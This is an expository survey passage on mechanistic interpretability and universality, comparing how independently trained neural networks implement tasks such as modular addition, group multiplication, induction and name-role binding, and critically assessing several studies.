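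McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this test to nine Pythia networks of about 70 million weights, trained from different seeds. He used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that learn a dictionary of directions and describe each state of the main network as a sum of a few of those directions. In most layers, a dictionary learned from one seed described another seed's activity worse than a constant guess. After he fitted one rotation per layer for each pair of networks, the same dictionary accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation. McCann concludes that independently trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

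The recovery is impressive, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Even after rotation, a dictionary entry's activity in one network had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity in the other, depending on the layer. Van der Wal and colleagues had also found that Pythia networks of the same size often disagree on individual questions, so these networks compute the same function only approximately.

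The rotations McCann fitted looked completely random, which is also hard to reconcile with his finding that dictionaries learned separately from two seeds matched closely before any rotation. In the middle layers, their best cosine similarity averaged above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If a random rotation in 512 dimensions separated two dictionaries of about 4,000 directions each, the best matches should average only about 0.16. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and others should check this discrepancy before relying on the claim of randomness.

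McCann also compared copies of a much smaller transformer that keeps track of nested brackets. The copies had the same fixed input and output weights but learned everything in between from different seeds. Three of the four copies he compared with the original matched its outputs almost exactly, within a limit he had set beforehand, and the fourth narrowly missed that limit. A rotation also made their internal activity largely interchangeable. But the copies failed a test based on what individual components contribute. McCann used the original to predict how much removing each component would damage a copy, and the predictions correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with the actual damage.

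### Matching interventions to an algorithm

None of the tests that compare activity can show whether a network uses the information it contains. For example, a "shortcut" network might have the same two units, x and y, as the plain network but answer −x, which names whoever isn't mentioned first. This answer is right for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" but wrong for "John loves John". The two networks' units match perfectly and their CKA score is 1, but the shortcut network ignores the second name.

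Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests what a network uses by intervening on it. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network, such as a unit, a head or a direction. The algorithm here could have two variables, the first and second name, and return the second. She then changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network by patching in activity from another sentence. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Two networks count as having the same mechanism if the same algorithm fits both, even if its variables match different parts of each network.

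For example, the researcher can run "John loves Mary" and replace the second name with the one from "Mary loves John". The algorithm then returns John. The plain network also returns John when she swaps its second unit, as does the rotated network when she swaps the activity along the direction that represents y. The shortcut network still returns Mary.

This test can also be too lenient. A "list" network, for example, could have a separate unit for each of the four sentences. Its answer would be the sum of the units for sentences in which John is loved, minus the sum of the others. This network is a lookup table, which Goodale and Mascarenhas say cannot explain systematicity. With the units in the order John–John, John–Mary, Mary–John and Mary–Mary, the direction (1, −1, 1, −1) represents the second name. If the researcher swaps the activity along that direction, the answer always changes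 as the algorithm predicts.

| Network | Best unit correlation with the plain network | CKA with the plain network | Swapping the second name has the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.71 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| List | 0.58 | 0.82 | Yes |

Matching units ranks the shortcut network as most like the plain one, while the test by intervention singles it out as different.

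The researcher can tell the list network from the plain one by choosing the direction from three sentences and testing it on the fourth. In the plain network, the direction she finds from the first three sentences is the second unit, and it also works for "Mary loves Mary". In the list network, the simplest direction that fits the first three sentences is (1, −1, 1, 0), which leaves out the unit for "Mary loves Mary". If she runs that sentence and swaps in John as the second name, the positive and negative contributions cancel and the network gives no answer. A more complicated way of matching variables to activity could hide this failure again, because a flexible enough matching procedure can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

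### More than one circuit in one network

Researchers who compare two networks usually assume that each has one circuit for the task, and that they can find it. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team trained very small networks on logical functions and examined every possible explanation of how they worked. Several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the test of causal abstraction for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

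Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their copying task, a model given a text such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. An automated method started from all the connections between a model's components and removed those that made little difference to the output until a small circuit remained. They ran it three times on each model for each of four ranges of word frequency and for a control set that mixed them, which gave 75 circuits.

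Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap between circuits found with words from different frequency ranges fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. The low overlap in the largest model does not by itself show that it processes rare and common words differently, because two circuits found in that model with fresh samples from the same frequency range overlapped by only 0.39 on average.

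The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. When connections found for only one frequency range were added to a core of shared ones, they improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When the team patched the model's state for a rare word into a run on common words, or the reverse, the output followed the patched state at least 94% of the time in these models.

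To check whether these tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one signal and to answer from memory after another. They kept six in which ablation showed that the two tasks relied on different components. In these, circuits for the two tasks overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same task. Connections specific to one task also did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, although it could still miss differences within a component or between positions in the text.

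It is unclear why one model yields so many circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may each be enough to do the task, or the model may really contain several routes to the same answer. Whatever the cause, if two searches in a single model can produce circuits that overlap by less than 40%, then a 40% overlap between circuits from two models is no evidence that their mechanisms differ. Researchers need to know how much circuits vary within each network before they can interpret differences between networks.

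### How coarse the description should be

With a coarser test, more networks count as having the same mechanism, but researchers learn less about how any of them works. Suppose that 40% of the networks from some recipe answer questions about John and Mary by copying place numbers, as Tang and colleagues' network does with its symbols, and another 25% compare the two sentences word by word. Under a fine description, the most common mechanism occurs in only 40% of networks. If researchers describe both mechanisms as "binding names to roles", 65% of the networks share a mechanism. But researchers can't predict from this coarser description that a network might fail beyond the highest place number it needed in training.

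Whether universality is strong or weak therefore depends partly on the level of description. If all networks learn circuits from one family, universality is weak for the circuits themselves but can still be strong for whatever members of the family have in common. Even in simple arithmetic, the answer can depend on the method of analysis. Earlier researchers had credited networks with two different circuits for adding numbers, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, found that the networks looked alike when they analysed whole groups of neurons together.

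Researchers can broaden a description of a mechanism only so far before it stops being useful. For example, they could define a family that includes both networks that bind names to roles and networks that have memorised every sentence. Nearly all networks that answer correctly might belong to it, but membership would not explain why a network that can handle "John loves Mary" can also handle "Mary loves John". A description explains systematicity only if it shows why any network that fits it must handle both sentences.

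This requirement rules out some levels of description. Behaviour is too coarse, because a complete phrase book can also produce the right answers. Representational geometry is more informative, but it doesn't show whether a network uses the information it represents, as the shortcut network illustrates. A full list of heads and connections might explain a single network's abilities, but two circuits from the same network can differ at that level, so the list is unlikely to apply unchanged to a network trained from another seed.

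The most promising level of description lies between geometry and wiring. At this level, the network stores names with their roles and looks them up by role, in the same way for any name. Smolensky's tensor products fit this description, as would a circuit that copies place numbers, but a lookup table and the shortcut do not. The description is general enough to cover networks with different heads, units and coordinates, but still specific enough to explain why the two sentences go together. Researchers can test it by using one set of names to find where a network stores roles, then intervening with different names.

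Real networks will probably fit such a description only to some degree, as the uneven accuracy of Lake and Baroni's network across colours suggests. If one network gives the predicted answer after 99% of swaps and another after 70%, whether they count as having the same mechanism depends on the threshold researchers set. Since a lower threshold makes a mechanism seem more widespread, researchers should set it before counting how many networks qualify.

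## Modular addition as a test case

Researchers have made more progress in extending explanations from one network to a whole class for modular addition than for anything in language. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For p = 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and the addition table has 113² = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some entries and test it on the rest.

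A network that only memorised its training entries would do no better than chance on the others, but many networks learn to fill in the whole table. This resembles systematicity, since the ability to add 40 and 70 then comes with the ability to add 41 and 70. The resemblance is limited because a + b equals b + a, so a network could add while ignoring the order of its inputs. Such a network couldn't tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Researchers have also studied a related task in which order matters, where the network works out the combined effect of two shuffles of a few cards.

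### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The network has one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ordinary units. They trained it on 30% of the addition table, or about 3,800 entries, using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The network soon got all its training entries right, but its accuracy on the rest of the table rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

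The finished network treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly proportional to

Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

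where the sum runs over a few frequencies. When c is the right answer, every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, its largest possible value.

Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4. The angles are 144° and 288°, which add up to 432°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 72°, the angle for 1. The scores are 1 for c = 1, 0.31 for c = 0 and c = 2, and −0.81 for c = 3 and c = 4. The network therefore outputs 1, the remainder when 6 is divided by 5.

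A second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. At k = 2, the numbers come in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 around the circle, so the runners-up are 3 and 4 instead of 0 and 2. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. Widening the gap matters more for large p. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one.

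Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives to all candidate answers for all pairs of numbers. Replacing the network's scores with this sum lowered its loss on the test entries. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

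They also tracked the mechanism through training by measuring how well the network did with only these five frequencies and without them. The circular mechanism grew gradually while the network was still failing on new entries, so for a while the network contained both the mechanism and memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. In runs without weight decay or a similar penalty, the late improvement never came, so whether the mechanism replaced memorisation depended on a detail of the learning rule.

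### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues reported broadly similar results for other primes, other numbers of layers and other shares of the addition table used for training. But transformers do not always learn to add this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm in networks that differed only modestly from Nanda's.

"The Clock and the Pizza" studies one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. Some had the usual learned attention, while others had fixed, uniform attention, so every position received the same mixture of information. The models with learned attention tended to use the algorithm just described, called the clock. It requires multiplying a number computed from a by a number computed from b, which attention makes possible.

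The networks with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza. It also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point midway between them. The direction of this midpoint is halfway between the two angles, or directly opposite, and doubling either direction gives the angle for a + b. The score for c at one frequency is then

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, makes some sums harder than others. With p = 5 and k = 1, for example, 3 + 3, 0 + 1 and 2 + 4 all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. If a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about the sum. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, in which different pairs are opposite.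 A pizza network got 33% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91% with three.

One test that Zhong and colleagues used to classify networks automatically compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The responses match in a pizza and generally differ in a clock. Another test measures how far the score of the right answer depends on the difference a − b. The result is 0 if only the difference matters and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network. They also isolated individual circles in the pizza network and found that the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

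To see what determines which mechanism a network learns, the researchers blended uniform and learned attention. Networks with mostly uniform attention developed pizzas and those with mostly learned attention developed clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary in between. Wider networks needed more learned attention to develop clocks. All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly, so their accuracy didn't reveal which mechanism they used. In terms of the earlier formula, a small change to the architecture changed P(C|R), the probability that the recipe produces a given mechanism, without changing how often the networks succeeded.

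The comparison also left out most of the successful networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. It is unclear how many of them used a different algorithm, because the criterion for a circle was strict. A network that used only circles would still fail it if one of its main directions mixed two frequencies. Clocks and pizzas are not known to account for most solutions, but a researcher who examined only the networks with clean circles could easily think they did.

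### Shuffles and families of solutions

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations in which combining any two gives another in the set and each can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. A network trained on this group reads two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The order usually changes the result, so the network has to keep track of which shuffle comes first.

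Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve all such tasks in essentially one way, using what mathematicians call representations. A representation assigns each operation a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for two operations gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of the plane. For shuffles, the simplest useful representation is a single number called the sign, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the shuffle and −1 if an odd number does. The sign alone narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 shuffles, and larger matrices can identify it completely.

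On their account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The candidate's score is the sum of the diagonal entries of this product. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest score. For rotations, the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is twice the clock's score at one frequency, so the clock is a special case of this method.

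Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. They checked whether the weights and activity lay mostly along the directions the algorithm predicts, and whether removing those directions ruined performance. But the networks did not all use the same representations. In 50 runs on shuffles of five cards, the sign representation and one representation by 4 × 4 matrices were the most common. Three others turned up less often, and one by 6 × 6 matrices never appeared. Most runs used two representations, but some used more.

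The researchers expected networks to learn the simplest representations but found only a loose tendency to do so. They took the results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, since the networks learned the same algorithm in every run but the representations varied. The 50 runs also give a rough idea of how likely each representation is.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same network architecture on shuffles of five and six cards, but argue that each unit, rather than helping to multiply matrices, helps answer a simple question about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves a particular card to a particular place. The shuffles for which the answer is yes form a coset, a block of the group with the same structure as the others.

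A unit can check whether two shuffles together move a card to a target place by comparing two intermediate places. The first is where the first shuffle puts the card, and the second is the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to the target. There are five possible places. The unit assigns them the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle, and the opposite numbers, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, for the second. If the two places match, the numbers add up to 0. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. Ordinary units output 0 for any negative sum, so one unit detects only some of the mismatches, and a second unit with the signs reversed detects the rest. With enough of these checks, the network can identify the combined shuffle.

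Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on five cards. If the account is right, reversing the sign of both numbers should do no harm, because a sum of 0 stays 0, but reversing only one should ruin the network. Accuracy was 100% when both signs were reversed and 0% when only one was. More surprisingly, the account also predicts that switching all the units after training to ignore the sign of their input should help the network, even though it never learned with such units, because each one could detect every mismatch by itself. The switch reduced the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

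Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own coset account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the product matrices almost exactly from the activity of the network's units, and removing that information ruined the network's performance. This shows that the network computes and uses something equivalent to the product matrices, but not that it computes it by multiplying matrices. The experiment with the modified units is more specific, and it favours the coset account.

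The dispute also affects how many mechanisms researchers count. Stander and colleagues found circuits that performed the same kind of computation in different runs but were concentrated on different representations. They count these as one circuit, but under the earlier account there would be two. Training many networks had shown that something recurs from run to run, but researchers needed further experiments to identify it.

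### Claims of unity

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks share a single solution to modular addition if they are described abstractly enough, although by then it had looked as though there was none. They compare the solution to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one problem with remainders into several smaller ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each fact rules out most candidates, and together they leave only 10.

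A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, so networks do something similar but less exact. At a given frequency, each unit responds to sums within some stretch of the circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set of sums an approximate coset. One unit leaves many candidate answers. A unit at a different frequency leaves a different set of candidates because the numbers come in a different order around the circle, and only the right answer is consistently in these sets.

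Their main test of sameness is whether the input to each unit is a cosine wave in a plus a cosine wave in b, both of the same frequency. They report that this holds, at least approximately, in the first layer of networks of both kinds, whatever the modulus or seed. A second test concerns how many frequencies a network needs. They prove that m frequencies chosen at random are enough, with probability at least ρ, for the right answer to beat every other by more than δm if

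m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 113, and eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks with learned input vectors on many different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow slowly in this way.

The abstract algorithm is informative because any network that carries it out properly will get all the sums right, including those it wasn't trained on. A memorised table doesn't fit the description. But the description leaves out how a network combines the two waves, which is where clocks and pizzas are supposed to differ, so we can't predict from it that a pizza will have trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. Networks with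 one hidden layer and no learned input vectors use all of them, about n/2.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and deny that clocks and pizzas differ in practice. They start from the same description of a unit, whose input is

cos(2πka/n + φ) + cos(2πkb/n + ψ),

and consider all the units with frequency k together. The shifts φ and ψ can vary from unit to unit. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the inputs to the whole group depend on only two quantities, cos(2πka/n) + cos(2πkb/n) and the corresponding sum of sines. These fill a disc and amount to the pizza's midpoint. If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs depend on both cosines and both sines separately, and they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc, which is why the paper counts both as one class of shapes, or manifolds.

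Neither case produces a clock at this stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks and found that the two shifts were usually close to equal, whether attention was learned or uniform. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published had a disc in its first layer of ordinary units. The test of sameness is partly statistical, comparing how the shifts are distributed across networks, and partly topological, using a computer program to count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in the pattern of activity. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one piece and one loop, and a torus has one piece, two loops and one cavity.

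This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer are more alike than they seemed, but "one class" is an overstatement. A network that received the vectors for a and b side by side, instead of added together, learned a torus rather than a disc. The program used to count loops also sometimes reported a disc where the researchers, checking by hand, found a circle with a small hole. The result doesn't rule out the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured, because they looked mainly at the final scores and not at the inputs to the first layer. Two networks could have the same shape at one stage and still treat distant pairs differently by the end.

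### Why training produces waves

Nearly all of these networks use waves of some kind, although a network could solve the task without them. None of the studies described so far explains why. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves mathematically from a general property of training, for a simplified network.

That property concerns the margin, which for one entry of the table is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. A network's margin is the smallest margin of any entry in the table. Making all the weights larger can always increase a network's margin, so it is only useful to compare margins between networks whose weights have the same total size.

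The simplified network has one hidden layer. A unit adds a number for a to a number for b, squares the result, and contributes

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are its weights. The derivation assumes that p is a prime greater than 2, that the network has at least 4(p − 1) units, and that it learns from the entire table. It also assumes a particular way of measuring the size of the weights: take the length of each unit's weight vector, cube it, add up the cubes, and take the cube root.

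The argument has four main steps.

1. Training minimises the loss plus a small penalty for large weights. By a theorem of Colin Wei and colleagues, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best networks by this standard approach the largest possible margin. It is therefore enough to find the networks with the largest margin.
2. The margin is hard to work with because it depends on the worst entry and the strongest wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues replace both with averages, over all entries and over all wrong answers. The averaged margin is never smaller than the real one, and it is simply a sum of contributions from the separate units, so one can look for the best unit by itself.
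3. Any set of weights for the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a sum of waves. Writing û(j) for the strength and phase of the wave with frequency j in u, and likewise for v and w, a unit's contribution is 2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ<sub>j≠0</sub> û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j). Each term multiplies three strengths at one frequency, while the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a unit divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of its former value and each product to 0.35, so the two products together come to only 0.71 of the original. The best unit puts everything into one frequency.
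4. Such units can form a network in which every entry has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie. The averages then equal the real margin, so no network can do better, and any network that does as well must consist of such units only. It must also use every frequency. In the example with p = 5, one frequency left the wrong answers with unequal scores, and the second brought them all to −0.5.

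So in any network with the largest margin, the weights u, v and w of each unit are cosine waves of a single frequency, and the phase of w is the sum of the other two phases. All (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that computes the whole table correctly without being organised by frequency, but its margin is smaller. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect training to produce waves rather than another correct solution. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met their assumptions, the margins came close to the predicted maximum and nearly every unit had a single frequency.

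Nanda and colleagues' transformer doesn't meet those assumptions. It has attention heads, learned input vectors and units that set negative inputs to zero instead of squaring them. It learned from 30% of the table, under ordinary weight decay. It does have enough units, with 512 compared to the 448 the theorem requires for p = 113. But the theorem's conclusion would be wrong for this transformer, because the largest margin requires all 56 frequencies and the transformer uses five. The derivation therefore doesn't explain the network that researchers first reverse-engineered, although it makes the network's use of waves less surprising.

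Some experiments partly fill this gap. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with the more common kind of unit and an ordinary penalty on the weights, and found that a typical unit had about 90% of its strength at one frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either learned input vectors or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, which may explain the difference.

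A second gap is that the theorem describes the best possible network, not how gradient descent reaches it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the features that emerge in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some features an advantage. The frequencies in each unit compete, and the outcome depends on their initial strengths and how well their phases happen to line up. This would explain what networks have in common, since training drives each unit towards one frequency, and how they differ, since the seed influences which one.

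Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, still say it is unclear how training picks out these circuits from the data. Their explanation, again for two-layer networks, is that the statistics of the addition table make the different frequencies develop almost independently. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a one-unit network need not settle on a single frequency, so the task and gradient descent alone don't guarantee single-frequency waves. This is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which requires at least 4(p − 1) units.

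### What language models lack

Researchers know the structure of modular addition completely. They can list every question with its answer and check a proposed mechanism against all of them, and mathematicians worked out group theory long before anyone trained a network on a group. Stander and colleagues point out that they had these advantages and still found the work difficult. Nobody can list all the sentences a language model should handle, and linguists still disagree about the rules that relate them.

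Training also takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. By repeating it, researchers discovered that clock algorithms give way to pizza algorithms and that some representations of shuffles are more common than others. For language models, even the collection that van der Wal and colleagues trained to study the effect of the random seed has only ten networks of each size, and the largest commercial models are far too expensive to train ten times.

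The derivation depends on a symmetry that ordinary text doesn't have. Adding 1 to a always shifts the answer by 1, so no entry in the table is special, and Morwani and colleagues can treat all entries alike. Swapping "John" and "Mary" throughout a collection of English texts would change how often each name appears and what the texts say about each person. No comparable theorem shows that a transformer trained on English has to bind names to roles, or under what conditions it would.

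## How far mechanisms recur across language and vision models

No theorem predicts what a language model will learn, so researchers have to train many networks and compare them. Most comparisons cover parts of a mechanism, such as single attention heads or units, because tracing a whole circuit in hundreds of networks would take too long. How much recurs depends heavily on which parts researchers compare and how they measure similarity.

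### Attention heads in 1,210 language models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of attention heads so far in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 networks in 26 configurations of a GPT-like transformer, which reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. Twenty-four of the configurations covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP layers or none, and two learning rules. They trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens of text. The other two were versions of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, each trained from five seeds on 9 billion tokens.

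They wanted to know whether two teams using the same layout and data would end up with the same heads. Their stability score compares where heads attend. For a given text, a head's attention pattern is a table with a row and a column for each token, and row i lists the share of attention that position i gives to itself and to each earlier token. Computing the score for one head takes four steps.

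1. Give the same text to two networks, write out each head's table as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. Shares of attention are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
2. Average this similarity over 100 texts.
3. Compare the head with every head in the same layer of the other network, and keep only the highest average.
4. Repeat this for all the other networks with the same configuration, and average the results.

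With N networks, the score of head h is therefore

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ<sub>n</sub> max<sub>j</sub> s(h, h<sub>j</sub><sup>n</sup>),

where h<sub>j</sub><sup>n</sup> is the jth head of that layer in network n and s is the average similarity from step 2.

For the text "Mary loves John", a head that always attends to the preceding token has the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first token attends to itself because it has no predecessor. If any head in the same layer of the other network does the same, step 3 finds it and the similarity is 1, whether it is the second head or the seventh.

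In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and the least stable layer was wider in deeper models. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was about 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the unstable heads had not simply moved to other layers.

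The learning rule clearly affected how stable the heads were. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and AdamW adds a form of weight decay. With AdamW, heads were more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers, but only slightly more stable in shallow models with MLP layers. The models predicted text almost equally well under either rule. Similarly, in modular addition, a change to the attention switched networks from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm without affecting their accuracy.

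Bali and colleagues suspect that AdamW helps by keeping weights small, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. However, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 across the 8- and 12-layer configurations. They also ablated heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, though these correlations were small and noisy. If the tendency is real, it makes generalising from one network harder, because some of the heads most worth explaining are the least likely to recur.

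### What a stability of 0.70 means

The score has no fixed chance level, so 0.70 does not by itself show that heads mostly recur. A head that attends to the preceding token does a different job from one in another network that always attends to the current token. Yet for "Mary loves John", their first rows agree, and only those, so their similarity is 1/3. For a text of 50 tokens it is 1/50. Scores can therefore fall as texts get longer even if the heads differ no more than before. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply between texts of 5 and 50 tokens. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but some of the drop may come from the way the score is calculated.

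Heads in the early and late layers also resembled one another within a single network, while those in the middle layers were more distinctive. If most heads in a layer do the same simple thing, each is easy to match with a head in another network. The 1.0 in layer 1 may therefore reflect a lack of variety as much as agreement on a particular mechanism. Comparing these results with untrained networks would help to settle this, since heads with random weights often spread their attention fairly evenly and can look alike without having learned anything.

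The score also compares only where heads attend, not what information they pass on. In two networks given "Mary loves John", a head in each might attend to "John" from the end of the question, but one could pass on the name and the other only the fact that the sentence has ended. Conversely, two networks could use the same mechanism but score low because one uses two heads for a job that the other does with one. Only interventions could distinguish these cases.

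Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was steadier across seeds than the heads that write to it. They suggest this may explain why the networks behave alike even when their heads don't match. But they measured the heads with the stability score and the residual stream with a version of centered kernel alignment, so the two sets of numbers are not on the same scale. The alignment measure can also miss differences in anything that varies little. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require using the same measure for both the heads and the stream.

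### Induction heads

Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, recur reliably across transformers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues found them in transformers of many sizes and observed that they form early in training, within a short period. The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, records at every position which token came just before it. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the position of "cat" now carries the information that "the" preceded it. When the text later ends in "the", the second head, the induction head, attends to the position whose recorded predecessor matches that token and raises the probability of "cat".

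Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared small transformers trained from four random seeds. Each had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The researchers made small changes to each head's weights and measured whether the changes that raised the overall loss also made a particular token less likely. Each token in its context therefore had 16 numbers, one per head, and they drew a map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together. In the network they studied most closely, two heads in the first layer attend to the preceding token and two in the second are induction heads. As this circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved away from the others on the map.

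The same kinds of token ended up in the same regions of the map for all four seeds, with some differences. This agreement is partly a visual judgement from four pictures. An earlier study of the same models provides firmer evidence. In it, Garrett Baker and colleagues used such numbers to distinguish the heads of the induction circuit in every seed.

Even when induction recurs across networks, the layers that implement it can vary. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, trained on a task that only an induction circuit can solve. The network has room for three such circuits, apparently one for each pair of layers. To identify which circuit a network had learned, the researchers rebuilt the network with each circuit alone and checked which version predicted best. They repeated this for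 several thousand seeds and found that the starting weights affect which circuit the network learns. But they allowed the weights to vary in only seven directions, so the proportion of networks that learn each circuit might differ under ordinary training.

Induction is perhaps the closest to systematicity of the mechanisms that researchers have found in many language models. The circuit compares tokens without depending on which tokens they are, so a network that can continue a repeated "Mary loves John" can also continue a repeated "John loves Mary". A lookup table would need an entry for each. But induction only repeats earlier text in its original order. After "Mary loves John", a model that could only do induction would complete a second "Mary loves" with "John", but couldn't answer who loves John.

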